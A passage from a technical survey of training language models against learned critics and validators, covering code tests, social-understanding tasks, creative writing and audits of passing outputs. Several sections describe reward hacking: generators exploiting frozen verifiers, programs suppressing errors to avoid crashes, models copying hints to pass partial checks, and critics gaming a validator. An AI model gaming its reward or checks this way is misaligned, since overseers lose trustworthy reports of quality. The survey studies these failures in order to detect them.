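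Wang, Yan and colleagues also used tests from the fully trained test writer as a fixed set to train a new code writer. It averaged 56.75, only 0.20 below the full system. This resembles the experiment missing from RLAC, in which the critic is trained first and then frozen. The result suggests that, at least for a model of this size, much of the benefit may come from the test writer's skill and less from its continued adaptation. *EvolveCoder*, by Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, also focuses on the tests. It revises them repeatedly, based on how candidate programs behave, to make them harder and less redundant.

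### Counting only crashes

ACE, by Huang and colleagues, removes expected outputs from the test writer's task. One model writes both the programs and the test inputs, with a separate set of added weights for each role. It writes 16 of each per problem, and the system records only whether each program crashes or runs out of time or memory.

An input counts as a good test if it crashes some programs but not others, and as a bad test if it crashes none, so training directly discourages easy inputs. If every program crashes, the system discards the input, which probably breaks the problem's rules. The test writer learns from these labels through KTO, which suits them because good and bad tests rarely come in equal numbers. The code writer learns by supervised fine-tuning on at most two of the 16 programs.

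Huang and colleagues say that ACE needs no correct programs, but like CURE, it still uses supplied tests. A program must pass at least 80% of them to enter the training data. ACE needs these tests because many bugs never cause a crash. For example, the faulty canvas function returns a blank grid without an error, so ACE's test writer would get no reward for the input that exposes the bug.

After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 30.4% to 38.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 23.2% to 29.3% on CodeContests, ahead of CURE on both. On MBPP it reached 28.8%, just below CURE's 29.5%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the trained test writer with random tests, a four-billion-parameter model's CodeContests score fell from 34.8% to 30.7%. In their main results, the full system scored 46.7% with the same model and benchmark, not 34.8%, so this smaller experiment may have used different conditions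 and is weaker evidence for the trained test writer.

They also warn that a program can cheat by catching every error it encounters and returning an arbitrary value, so that it never crashes. Such a program would pass all of ACE's generated inputs, and only the supplied tests could reject it. RLAC's validator would confirm a failure as soon as the critic found an input on which that value differed from the reference solution's output.

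## Tasks with no ground truth

The validators for biographies and code rely on Wikipedia or on running the code, which neither the generator nor the critic can influence. Neither method can determine whether a speaker in a video was joking or whether a short story works. For tasks like these, developers usually have to use another language model as the validator, and its verdict may be no more reliable than the critic's claim.

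### A language model as the validator

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* describes a version of RLAC with this kind of validator. The researchers built it from code attached to the RLAC submission, as a baseline for their own method, RLCE (reinforcement learning with comparative evidence). The generator, critic and validator all start as Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters that reads text and images, and only the validator stays frozen.

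In one clip, a woman says that her two children have finished their master's degrees but are unemployed. The generator receives video frames and a transcript, but no audio. It has to describe her sentiment with one of seven phrases, from "highly negative" to "highly positive", and justify the choice in one to three sentences. The dataset labels the clip "negative", but the reward never uses this label.

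Suppose the generator answers "positive" and explains that her children have finished their degrees. The response then goes through three steps:

1. The critic gives a reason, copies the exact words it considers wrong, and restates them as a claim of at most 20 words.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model checks that the claim comes from the quoted words. It does not see the clip.
3. The validator reads the claim alongside the frames and transcript, and decides whether they support it.

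Wu and colleagues' critic identifies an error by its sentence number, but these responses are so short that the error is usually a phrase. The second step serves the same purpose as the entailment test for biographies. In the third step, the validator sees neither the rest of the response nor any sign that a critic chose the claim. The researchers expected that knowing a critic had chosen the claim would make the validator more likely to reject it.

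The result depends heavily on which words the critic quotes. If it quotes the justification, the validator will find that the children finished their degrees, and the wrong answer will pass. If it quotes "positive", the validator has to judge the woman's sentiment itself, much as it would without a critic.

The validator also answers "no" whether the evidence contradicts a claim or only fails to support it, which favours the critic. "She is disappointed" may be true, but a few silent frames and one sentence of transcript might not establish it, so the generator has an incentive to stick to what is explicit in the transcript.

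The researchers trained both models with GRPO instead of DPO. The verdict determines 80% of the reward, and correct formatting determines the rest. When a claim gets no verdict, the generator receives its group's average reward, so validator failures do not penalize it. Training ran for five rounds on 600 clips, with eight responses per clip. To save compute, the researchers trained the critic on only one of the eight responses per clip, so it received less training than the original design called for.

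### Results on social understanding

The table shows changes in score from the untrained model, in percentage points. The plain judge is a frozen copy of the starting model that labels each answer correct or incorrect.

| Task | Untrained score | Plain judge | RLAC | RLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA: why someone in a video acted as they did | 55.25 | +2.08 | +1.50 | +3.23 |
| MOSEI: a speaker's sentiment | 64.86 | +2.49 | +2.29 | +6.07 |
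| UR-FUNNY: whether a remark is humorous | 63.11 | −2.67 | −1.15 | +6.35 |
| PrefEval: following a user's earlier preferences | 44.72 | +2.01 | +10.55 | +30.66 |

On the three video tasks, RLAC does about as well as asking the model whether the answer is right. It scores slightly lower on two tasks and 1.5 points higher on humour, but the humour test set has only 224 clips, and the judge's score varied by more than 1.5 points between runs.

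PrefEval is different because the validator can check a claim about the user against what the user wrote. A user states or implies a preference early in a conversation, several unrelated exchanges follow, and the model then has to answer a question in a way that respects the preference. Improving on this task does not require training a critic, since a method that scores responses against a fixed list of criteria gained 11.73 points.

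The number of training runs is unclear. The results tables give averages over three runs, the appendix mentions "one RLAC run per task", and the PrefEval scores fit two. Each of PrefEval's three parts has 199 test questions, and RLAC's average of 60.05% on one part equals 119.5 correct answers. That average is possible with two runs but not with one or three, and the reported standard deviation of 0.35 is what two runs differing by one answer would give. RLCE's PrefEval scores also fit two runs.

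For every method in the experiment, the researchers still used labelled validation examples to choose which saved version of the model to test. A developer with no labels would have to choose some other way.

### Comparing two interpretations

RLCE uses the same frozen model as its validator, but the validator looks for evidence that favours one answer over another rather than checking whether a single answer is wrong.

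For the woman with unemployed children, suppose the generator's responses include both "positive" and "negative". The frozen model writes tests in each direction. A test for "positive" might be that she mentions an achievement, and one for "negative" that she describes a present hardship. The validator checks each test against the clip without seeing the answers and replies yes, no or unknown. Each answer $a$ then gets the score

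$$V(a) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t\in T_a^+} z(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t\in T_a^-} z(t)$$

where $T_a^+$ contains the $n_+$ tests that favour $a$, $T_a^-$ contains the $n_-$ tests that favour its rivals, and $z(t)$ is 1 if the clip satisfies test $t$ and 0 if it does not. If the clip satisfies one of three tests for "positive" and two of three for "negative", the scores are −0.33 and +0.33. Every response that answered "negative" earns the reward.

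An achievement and a hardship can both be present, so checking one claim at a time gives little evidence about which answer is right. RLCE also drops tests the validator marks unknown, whereas the RLAC adaptation treats missing support as a failure.

Individual verdicts from this validator are only slightly better than chance. With a single test, RLCE picked the right answer 54% of the time for sentiment and 56% for humour, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 12 tests, it reached 69% and 66%. In this adaptation, RLAC's generator is rewarded on one claim per response, so it can't average over several verdicts within a response.

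The researchers also tested versions of RLCE with parts removed, training each version once. Writing tests for each answer separately, instead of for pairs of answers, lowered the PrefEval score from 77.77 to 68.51. That is still well above RLAC's 55.27, so comparing answers in pairs accounts for only part of RLCE's lead. Keeping the same tests throughout training lowered the score to 46.57, barely better than no training.

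The model that writes RLCE's tests never changes, so this last result is not evidence that the critic must keep learning. Tests written in advance fail here, but a frozen model that writes new ones does well. Its tests change because they respond to the generator's new answers, and a fixed critic in RLAC would also respond to new answers.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Creative writing is even harder to reduce to claims, because a flaw such as a dull ending is not a false statement. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) judge a critique by how the writer uses it. The writer produces a draft, the critic suggests changes, and the writer revises. A large language model then reads the task, draft, critique and revision, and scores the critique from 1 to 10.

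A critique scores high only if it names a real weakness, the writer follows it, and the revision improves in that respect. If improvement alone were rewarded, a useless critique would get credit whenever the writer improved the draft unaided.

A good critique can also be too hard for the writer model to follow. For a martial-arts story, a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, rivalry, climax and ending, while an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival. A judge rated the larger critic's advice higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the 8-billion-parameter writer followed the smaller critic's advice far better, scoring 8.75 out of 10 for adherence against 3.50.

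Kim and colleagues train the critic with GRPO on four critiques of the same draft. They then train the writer with DPO, pairing a revision with its draft whenever a judge that has not seen the critique prefers the revision. These pairs come closer to targeted correction, which RLAC's biography pairs lack, because each revision is based on the draft it is paired with.

One experiment measured revisions before the writer was trained, to find out how much the critiques contribute. The drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing.

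| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's advice on a different draft | +0.55 |
| Advice from an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | +1.49 |
| Advice from a critic rewarded only for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Advice from a critic trained with the full score | +2.78 |

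About a third of the largest gain would have come from rewriting without advice. The rest depends on the advice matching the draft, since the same critic's advice about another text helped less than no advice.

After DPO the differences are smaller. The writer scored 75.63 with the critic rewarded only for better revisions, 75.96 with the full score, and 76.72 when critic and writer trained in turn for three rounds. The reported uncertainty covers repeated sampling from one trained model but not repeated training, so the gap between the first two scores in particular may be chance. The evidence for joint training is better from human readers, who compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. They preferred the jointly trained writer on 36 prompts and the other writer on five.

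In this system the critic wins when the writer improves, so it gains nothing by inventing faults that the writer cannot fix. The scoring model still determines what counts as an improvement. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions independently, and it agreed with the original scoring model on 77.9% of the pairs that both could rank. This makes it less likely that the measured improvements reflect a quirk of one model, but the two models may share preferences that human readers do not have.

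### A good detector can be a bad reward

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) report a failure that seems to be a problem for any method with a learned critic. They trained a small agent on customer-service tasks and penalised actions that broke a rule, such as skipping a required check. A program detected the violations in one version, while the model itself acted as the critic in another.

The critic found every violation, and 94% of the actions it flagged were violations. But agents trained with the critic as the reward committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, while agents trained with the program committed 0.38 and had a success rate of 0.33. Freezing the critic did not change the results, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to its wrong flags rather than its changing behaviour.

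The remaining 6% is the share of flags that are wrong, although they call it a false-positive rate. The actual false-positive rate, the share of permitted actions that drew a penalty, may be much higher. For example, if 80% of the actions were violations, a critic with this record would flag about a quarter of the permitted ones.

The evidence is also thin. The program's success rate of 0.33 has a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. The critic was a model with 1.7 billion parameters judging its own actions, and the experiment used only penalties, which can teach an agent to do nothing. In Python experiments by Plesner and colleagues, random errors at a similar rate did little damage, which is a reason to doubt that 6% generally makes training fail.

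A second experiment, with a larger model, supports the same conclusion. A critic with four billion parameters predicted failed airline customer service conversations better than a set of written rules, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63 against 0.23. When the critic supplied the reward, performance fell from 0.01 to zero, whereas training on task success alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

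A separate validator answers this objection for the critic's errors. RLAC's critic is wrong in about 60% of its claims, far more often than Li and Shi's, but training still works because the lookup filters out most of the wrong claims. When the validator is a language model, the wrong flags come from the validator's own errors, and the critic learns to make claims that the validator wrongly confirms.

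### What language models accept as proof

The grading errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their medical and science experiments show what such a validator is likely to miss. They sorted 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that all three stronger models rejected. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 34.6%, the grader treated a point as stated when the answer omitted it or only implied it. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

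These proportions were nearly the same for a weak grader and a strong one, although the weak grader made about seven times as many errors. Some models are much too lenient to use as graders. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria, as judged by the stronger models, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8%.

The form of RLAC's claims guards against some of this. A 20-word claim about one quoted phrase is unlikely to be only half true, and the check against the quotation stops the critic from attributing to the generator a claim it didn't make. The validator can still wrongly conclude that the clip supports a claim.

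Better grading also did not make the answers better overall. After training with the stronger grader, the three judge models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they followed the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, so the model learned to include more. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, but all three judges had the same overall preferences.

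A validator checks only the criteria or claims it is given, so it cannot correct other problems in a response. RLAC's critic could raise them, but its instructions in the social-understanding experiments forbid objections to length, tone or style. A response full of true but irrelevant remarks would therefore pass.

### When the validator takes the critic's word

The validator could reach better-informed verdicts if it received the critic's argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic's argument helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. It used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions, so the judge's verdicts could be checked. The critic could agree with the answer or dispute it. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the stronger model's defence of its answer.

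The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers) by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, macro-F1 changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

In the successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and they summarised its disagreement as testimony. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is impossible to tell from these five pairings which condition matters more.

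The RLAC adaptation avoids the testimony problem by hiding the critic from the validator. It does not meet the other condition at the start of training, when the critic and validator are the same model. Training may give the critic an advantage, but the critic learns only from the validator's verdicts, so a rising hit rate could mean that it has become better at finding mistakes or at finding claims the validator wrongly rejects.

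Hiding the critic from the validator also withholds the critic's evidence. In the successful debates, the critic could give the judge concrete evidence to check, such as an input on which the program fails. A validator could receive that input, or a pair of quoted sentences, without seeing the critic's opinion. The generator would not need a chance to respond, at least on tasks like these, since Elasky and colleagues found that removing all rebuttals made no measurable difference.

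### Failure claims that carry their own evidence

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such evidence a **witness**. A witness proves that an answer is wrong, and a person can verify it by reading only a short part of the answer. For example, someone who could not check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one line follows from the line before it. The paper uses witnesses to compare models on mathematics too difficult for people to grade in full.

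A contradiction is the simplest kind of failure to check without an answer key. If someone in a biography is born in 1952 and turns 30 in 1992, the critic can quote both statements and the validator only has to subtract. The validator does not have to determine which statement is wrong, because the biography fails either way.

A counterexample works when the task states a rule that every correct output must obey. For example, the critic could ask the faulty canvas function to resize a full 2 by 2 canvas to 2 by 2. The function returns a blank grid when it should return the canvas unchanged, which proves the bug without a reference solution. Other bugs would need other rules, and some don't break any rule simple enough to state.

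A quotable passage is enough when the task supplies its own source. If a user has said they dislike electric cars and the model recommends one without comment, the critic can quote both. A program can confirm that each quotation is exact, so the validator only has to judge whether the two passages conflict. This is probably the closest PrefEval comes to checking an answer by lookup.

In the humour task, a critic cannot show whether a clip is a joke, even by quoting all of it. One clip, which the dataset labels as humorous, consists of the line "i arranged for his plane to be delayed". Marro and colleagues accept that subjective judgements have no witnesses, and that neither do some claims that a thing exists when nobody can produce an example of it.

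Their procedure also allows for disputes with no clear answer. A panel of models that took no part in the exchange votes on each claim, and people decide when the vote is not unanimous. The procedure drops any case they can't resolve. RLAC produces thousands of claims per round, too many for people to settle, but a developer could let the validator answer "unresolved" and leave those claims out of training. The critic would then get no reward for an objection that the evidence can't settle.

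## Judging a training run and what a pass means

A generator's pass rate rises when its outputs improve, but it also rises when the critic gets worse at finding errors. Suppose half the functions for a coding task contain a bug, and the critic exposes a faulty function 80% of the time. With one test per function and a perfect validator, 60% of the functions pass. The pass rate rises to 80% if training halves the number of faulty functions, or if that number stays the same and the critic's chance of exposing one falls to 40%.

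If $w$ is the share of outputs that are wrong and $d$ is the **exposure rate**, the chance that one attempt by the critic exposes a wrong output, then

$$\text{pass rate} = 1 - wd$$

The training record contains only the product $wd$, the hit rate. Wu and colleagues call their code critic's hit rate its "detection rate", but a value of 42.3% does not mean the critic caught 42.3% of the faulty functions. If half the functions were faulty, it caught about 85% of the faulty ones.

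Invalid claims make the pass rate even harder to interpret, because they count as passes. If the validator confirms 44% of valid claims and 10% of all claims are invalid, the pass rate is 60%. If 30% are invalid, the pass rate rises to 69%, even though the outputs and the valid claims haven't changed.

More detailed logging cannot solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with a fixed automatic check. It compares a case where every accepted output is correct with a case where some accepted outputs are wrong. The check returns the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same outputs, rewards and updates, and any alarm based on the training record goes off equally often. RLAC's critic changes during training, but the same reasoning applies to any error that the critic never names or the validator never confirms,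 so detecting such errors requires information from outside the record.

### What to log each round

A developer therefore needs a quality check that training never uses. For biographies, people could check every statement in a small sample against sources other than Wikipedia, since FactScore supplies both the training signal and the usual test. For code, the developer could hold out some tests.

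*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) shows that such a check can catch a training run that starts to get worse. The system trains a generator against a critic that learns to tell real data from generated data. In all three runs, an outside measure improved for 15 to 20 steps, peaking at 16% to 22% better than a baseline, then worsened as the generator began to exploit the critic. By step 50, one run was 25% worse than the baseline and the other two had lost almost all their gains.

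The critic's accuracy would have been a confusing basis for choosing which version to keep. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it fell from 0.62 to 0.51 around the turning point, then rose to 0.64 as the generator got worse. The researchers used the outside measure to choose. The chosen versions were 19.4% better than the baseline on the data used to choose them and 17.5% better on new data, so the final score should come from examples not used in the choice.

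The table combines the outside check with measurements that RLAC already produces. Most patterns have more than one possible cause, so the remedies often begin with another measurement.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate falls and outside quality rises | The generator is correcting its errors | Continue, and add claims per output if few groups are mixed |
| Hit rate falls and outside quality stalls or falls | The generator has learned to avoid what the critic looks for | Train the critic further and return to an earlier generator |
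| Hit rate rises and outside quality stalls or falls | The critic has improved, the generator has worsened, or the validator is confirming false claims | Check a sample of confirmed failures by hand |
| Invalid claims become more common | The critic misquotes outputs or proposes inputs the task forbids | Clarify the instructions and train on more pairs with an invalid claim as the rejected half |
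| Claims cover fewer subjects or repeat the same test | The critic is reusing claims that succeeded before | Remove duplicates and favour confirmed claims of rarer kinds |
| Outputs get shorter or contain fewer true statements | The generator is leaving out anything doubtful | Add checks for completeness or strengthen the KL penalty |
| Few groups contain both a pass and a failure | The checks are too strict or too lenient, or the outputs are nearly identical | Change the number of claims, redraw groups or add tasks |
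| KL divergence grows without a gain in outside quality | The generator is exploiting the critic or validator | Stop and return to the best version on the outside check |
| Outside quality dips in the first rounds | The critic is still weak, or the change is noise | Repeat the measurement, then train the critic alone for a few rounds |

A small change in the share of correct outputs may be sampling noise. If an outside check finds half of 100 outputs correct, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a five-point drop in one round is weak evidence of a real change.

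Two further tests help separate changes in the generator from changes in the critic. The developer can measure each round's critic's exposure rate directly by running it on a fixed collection of outputs known to be faulty, and can also run stored critics from earlier rounds on new outputs. If those stored critics start finding more failures, old errors have probably returned.

*RL-ADA* (2026) uses frozen opponents to decide when to stop training a dialogue agent. Training lasts between three and eight matches. Within those limits, it ends when the agent wins at least 60% of its encounters in two consecutive matches and its win rate changes by no more than five percentage points between them. Freezing the opponents makes matches comparable, but an agent can also win by learning their habits, as the generator seems to have done with RLAC's fixed critic, so a rule like this still needs an outside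 check.

### A search against a frozen verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured how well a search can do when the check guiding it is a learned model. Each task has a hidden program of four steps, chosen from six operations on whole numbers: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, change the sign and square. The search has to find a program that gives the same outputs as the hidden one on eight inputs. A candidate program's true quality is the share of the eight outputs it gets right.

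The learned verifier predicts a program's quality without running it. It is a simple statistical model fitted to 1,000 random programs with known scores, and it uses the program's length, the operations it contains and which operations are adjacent. At each of 250 steps, the search tries 16 changes to the current program and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Reddy M and Karmakar ran this search on 40 tasks and compared three verifiers.

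| Verifier | Programs run to guide each search | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and frozen | 0 | 0.178 |
| Learned and refitted every 25 steps | 250 | 0.297 |
| Runs every candidate | 4,000 | 0.869 |

When the verifier was frozen, the predicted score reached its maximum within about 15 steps, while true quality stayed at 0.178. In the second version, the system periodically ran 25 programs that the search had visited and refitted the verifier on the results. True quality was still rising when the search ended, but it remained far below the level reached by running every candidate, because the verifier still scored programs by superficial features.

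The frozen verifier overrated the programs it led to by only 0.037. A small gap like this between predicted and true quality is weak evidence that a run is going well, because the search can be stuck at a poor solution that the verifier scores almost correctly.

In a larger replication, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, refitting at first gave no advantage with the same kind of search (0.207, against 0.211 for the frozen verifier). Reddy M and Karmakar traced this to the search comparing new candidates with a score from before the refit. After they corrected the comparison, refitting reached 0.282.

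Another experiment used 400 steps of GRPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python. The refitted versions updated the verifier every 25 steps with labels for 10% of recent outputs.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final result when the tests are run | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier refitted on a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
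| Verifier refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Running the tests on every output | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The frozen verifier gave the highest reward to the worst model. That model's answers had shrunk to about 17 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 44 for the model whose verifier learned from test results. Output length would therefore have been a useful warning. The table reports only one run per method. Even the model trained on real test results ended well below its peak, so reward hacking does not explain every decline.

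Reddy M and Karmakar planned to use the verifier's error on newly tested outputs as a warning signal, because they expected it to track the gap between reward and true quality. The rank correlation over 15 refits was only 0.06, so the error was not a reliable signal, although refitting did repair much of the reward.

RLAC runs every test its critic proposes, so only the choice of tests depends on a learned model.

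### How much of the error an audit must reach

Moya and colleagues studied a check that covers only part of each answer. Their language model, with half a billion parameters, has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 112122 should become 121221122121. The check covers only the last two digits. Every prompt also includes a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint passes with a wrong answer.

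The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with wrong endings. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, using 320 answers in all. On new problems, the share of answers the check accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs.

At that acceptance rate, only about 5% of groups of eight answers would have contained a failure. The model would have had almost nothing left to learn from, and the run would have looked like it had converged on a good solution.

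In this experiment, an **audit** reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. The system uses the results to adjust each update so that the audited errors become less likely, but first removes any part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when the system audited every accepted answer, which took about 293 audits per run, and 95.2% when it audited each accepted answer with a probability of one in four, which took 72.

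Those audits were random, so every kind of accepted error had a chance of being found. The researchers tested fixed audit sets in a simulation without a language model. It had eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 wrong answers that the check accepted and 16 that it rejected. A small neural network used four numerical features to assign a probability to each answer, and each of the three types of answer began with a third of the total probability. The audit set never changed, and it covered a fraction of the accepted answers that ranged from none to all.

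The total probability of the accepted errors stayed high when the fixed set exposed only a small part of them, and fell close to zero when it exposed more. An audit set does not have to contain every error, because making one answer less likely also affects answers with similar features, but it has to contain enough errors to push the model in the right direction.

Seventy-two audits were enough partly because the language model had one easy way to cheat. A biography generator, by contrast, makes many unrelated mistakes, so audits that find wrong dates may do little to reduce invented awards. In RLAC, a developer could draw a new random sample of passing outputs each round, check them exhaustively, and use any faulty ones as the rejected outputs in preference pairs.

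### What a person can conclude from a pass

Someone overseeing the finished generator usually wants to know how likely a particular output is to be wrong after the critic has failed to find a fault. Suppose 30% of outputs are wrong, the critic exposes a wrong output 40% of the time, and the validator never fails a correct one. If two attempts are independent, a wrong output survives both with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The chance that a surviving output is wrong is

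$$\frac{0.3\times0.36}{0.3\times0.36+0.7} \approx 0.13$$

Two failed attempts therefore reduce the chance of error from 30% to 13%, under assumptions that are too favourable.

Two attempts by the same critic are not independent, because its knowledge and tendencies are the same each time. If it lacks information about where Amina Wadud taught, it will probably miss a false statement about her career again. An output that passes the first attempt is more likely to contain an error that the critic is bad at detecting, so we learn less from the second attempt than from the first.

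The table compares three critics that each expose an average of 40% of errors on the first attempt. The first is equally likely to expose any error. The second critic's chance of missing an error varies between outputs according to a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this distribution to describe how often language models fail at problems of differing difficulty. With the parameters used here (0.6 and 0.4), the critic finds some errors almost always and others almost never. The third critic exposes half of the wrong outputs 80% of the time and never exposes the other half.

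| Failed attempts | Every error equally easy to find | Difficulty varies | Half the wrong outputs never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| 4 | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10% | 18% |

These critics' results look the same after one attempt but differ greatly after ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern for models that attempt the same problems repeatedly. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially on any one problem, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly if enough of them have a success rate near zero. For the second critic, doubling a large number of attempts removes only about a quarter of the remaining errors. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) adds that correlations between repeated samples reduce the effective number of attempts.

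Training against the critic makes its passes less informative. Suppose the generator learns to correct every error that the third critic can expose. The share of wrong outputs falls from 30% to 15%, but the critic can't find any of the remaining errors. A pass therefore leaves the chance of error at 15%, however many times the critic tries. An overseer who still relied on the original figures would think that four failed attempts had reduced the chance of error to 5%.

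The starting error rate matters too. If only 4% of biographies are flawless, as the earlier estimate for RLAC's best generator suggests, and each claim has a 40% chance of exposing a faulty biography, then a biography that survives four independent claims still has a 76% chance of containing an error.

Measuring the remaining error directly is safer because it doesn't assume independence. An overseer can have people fully check a random sample of passing outputs. If 300 such outputs contain no errors, the error rate among passes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That result applies only to the tasks and the version of the generator in the sample. A second, separately trained critic helps only to the extent that it finds errors the first one misses. A confirmed failure can also be mistaken, because a skilled critic can find statements that the validator wrongly rejects.

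### Using a critic to ration checks

When a full check takes a lot of time or computation, a critic can help decide which outputs should get one. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics for agents that improve machine-learning programs, where checking an idea means training and testing a model. The critics predicted whether a proposed change would improve the current program, make no difference or make it worse. Their training data included the results of real runs. On new examples, the critic with 9 billion parameters was right 60.7% of the time and the one with 35 billion was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

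The critics were first used to choose which proposed changes to run. At each step, Gemini proposed 16 changes, the critic judged each one 16 times, and the system ran only the change with the most votes for improvement. With 30 runs per task, the average score over 11 domains rose from 38.77 without a critic to 41.51 with the smaller critic. Nearly half of that gain came from the language-model tasks, where an untrained critic did about as well. Leaving those tasks out reduces the gain from 2.7 points to about 1.6.

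The critics were more useful for training the model that proposes ideas. If at least 13 of the critic's 16 votes agreed, the majority verdict determined the reward. Otherwise, the system ran the idea. Only 36.3% of ideas needed a run, so 10,000 runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. A nine-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 25.21, compared with 19.57 when every idea was run. The 2.75-fold saving is in runs only and excludes the critic's 16 judgements per idea.

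Agreement among votes is an imperfect sign of reliability. On the test examples, this rule sent about 30% of ideas to a real run and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. The critic was confident in the remaining errors, which would go straight into training. Because the votes come from one model, they can share a mistake, as can repeated searches for a fault.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) reports a similar benefit without training the critic. Frozen language models chose which experiments a research agent should run. The agent matched its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours. Its average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the critic only read the proposals, and to 0.729 when the critic could also run small pilot experiments.

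A critic can be accurate without helping to choose which proposals to try. If only 5% of proposals would succeed, a critic that rejects all of them is right 95% of the time but gives no reason to try one before another. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be one reason further GRPO training during a search gave inconsistent results, since improvements become rarer as the program gets better. A more useful measure is how many of the few proposals the critic ranks highest succeed, compared with the same number picked at random.

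A critic can also keep choosing the wrong things to check. In *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), a language model guides an automated search for machine-learning models. In one run, it found a strong model in the first round and endorsed that model in every later round, but the alternatives it proposed got steadily worse. The system kept the early model but missed the better ones an unguided search would have found.

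The best way to choose examples for improving a critic is also unsettled. On Reddy M and Karmakar's small programs, 150 labels for programs the verifier selected improved the critic more than 1,500 labels for random programs. On real Python code, 240 labels for selected examples did no better than 720 for random ones.

It therefore makes sense to check some outputs at random. Suppose a person can fully check 100 of 1,000 outputs. They could check the 70 that the critic considers most suspicious or is least sure about, then draw 30 at random from the other 930. If 3 of the 30 are wrong, about 93 of the 930 probably are too. Random checks find fewer errors per check than targeted ones, but they help estimate how many errors the critic misses. Thirty is a small sample, though, and even if all 30 were correct, as many as 10% of the 930 could be wrong.
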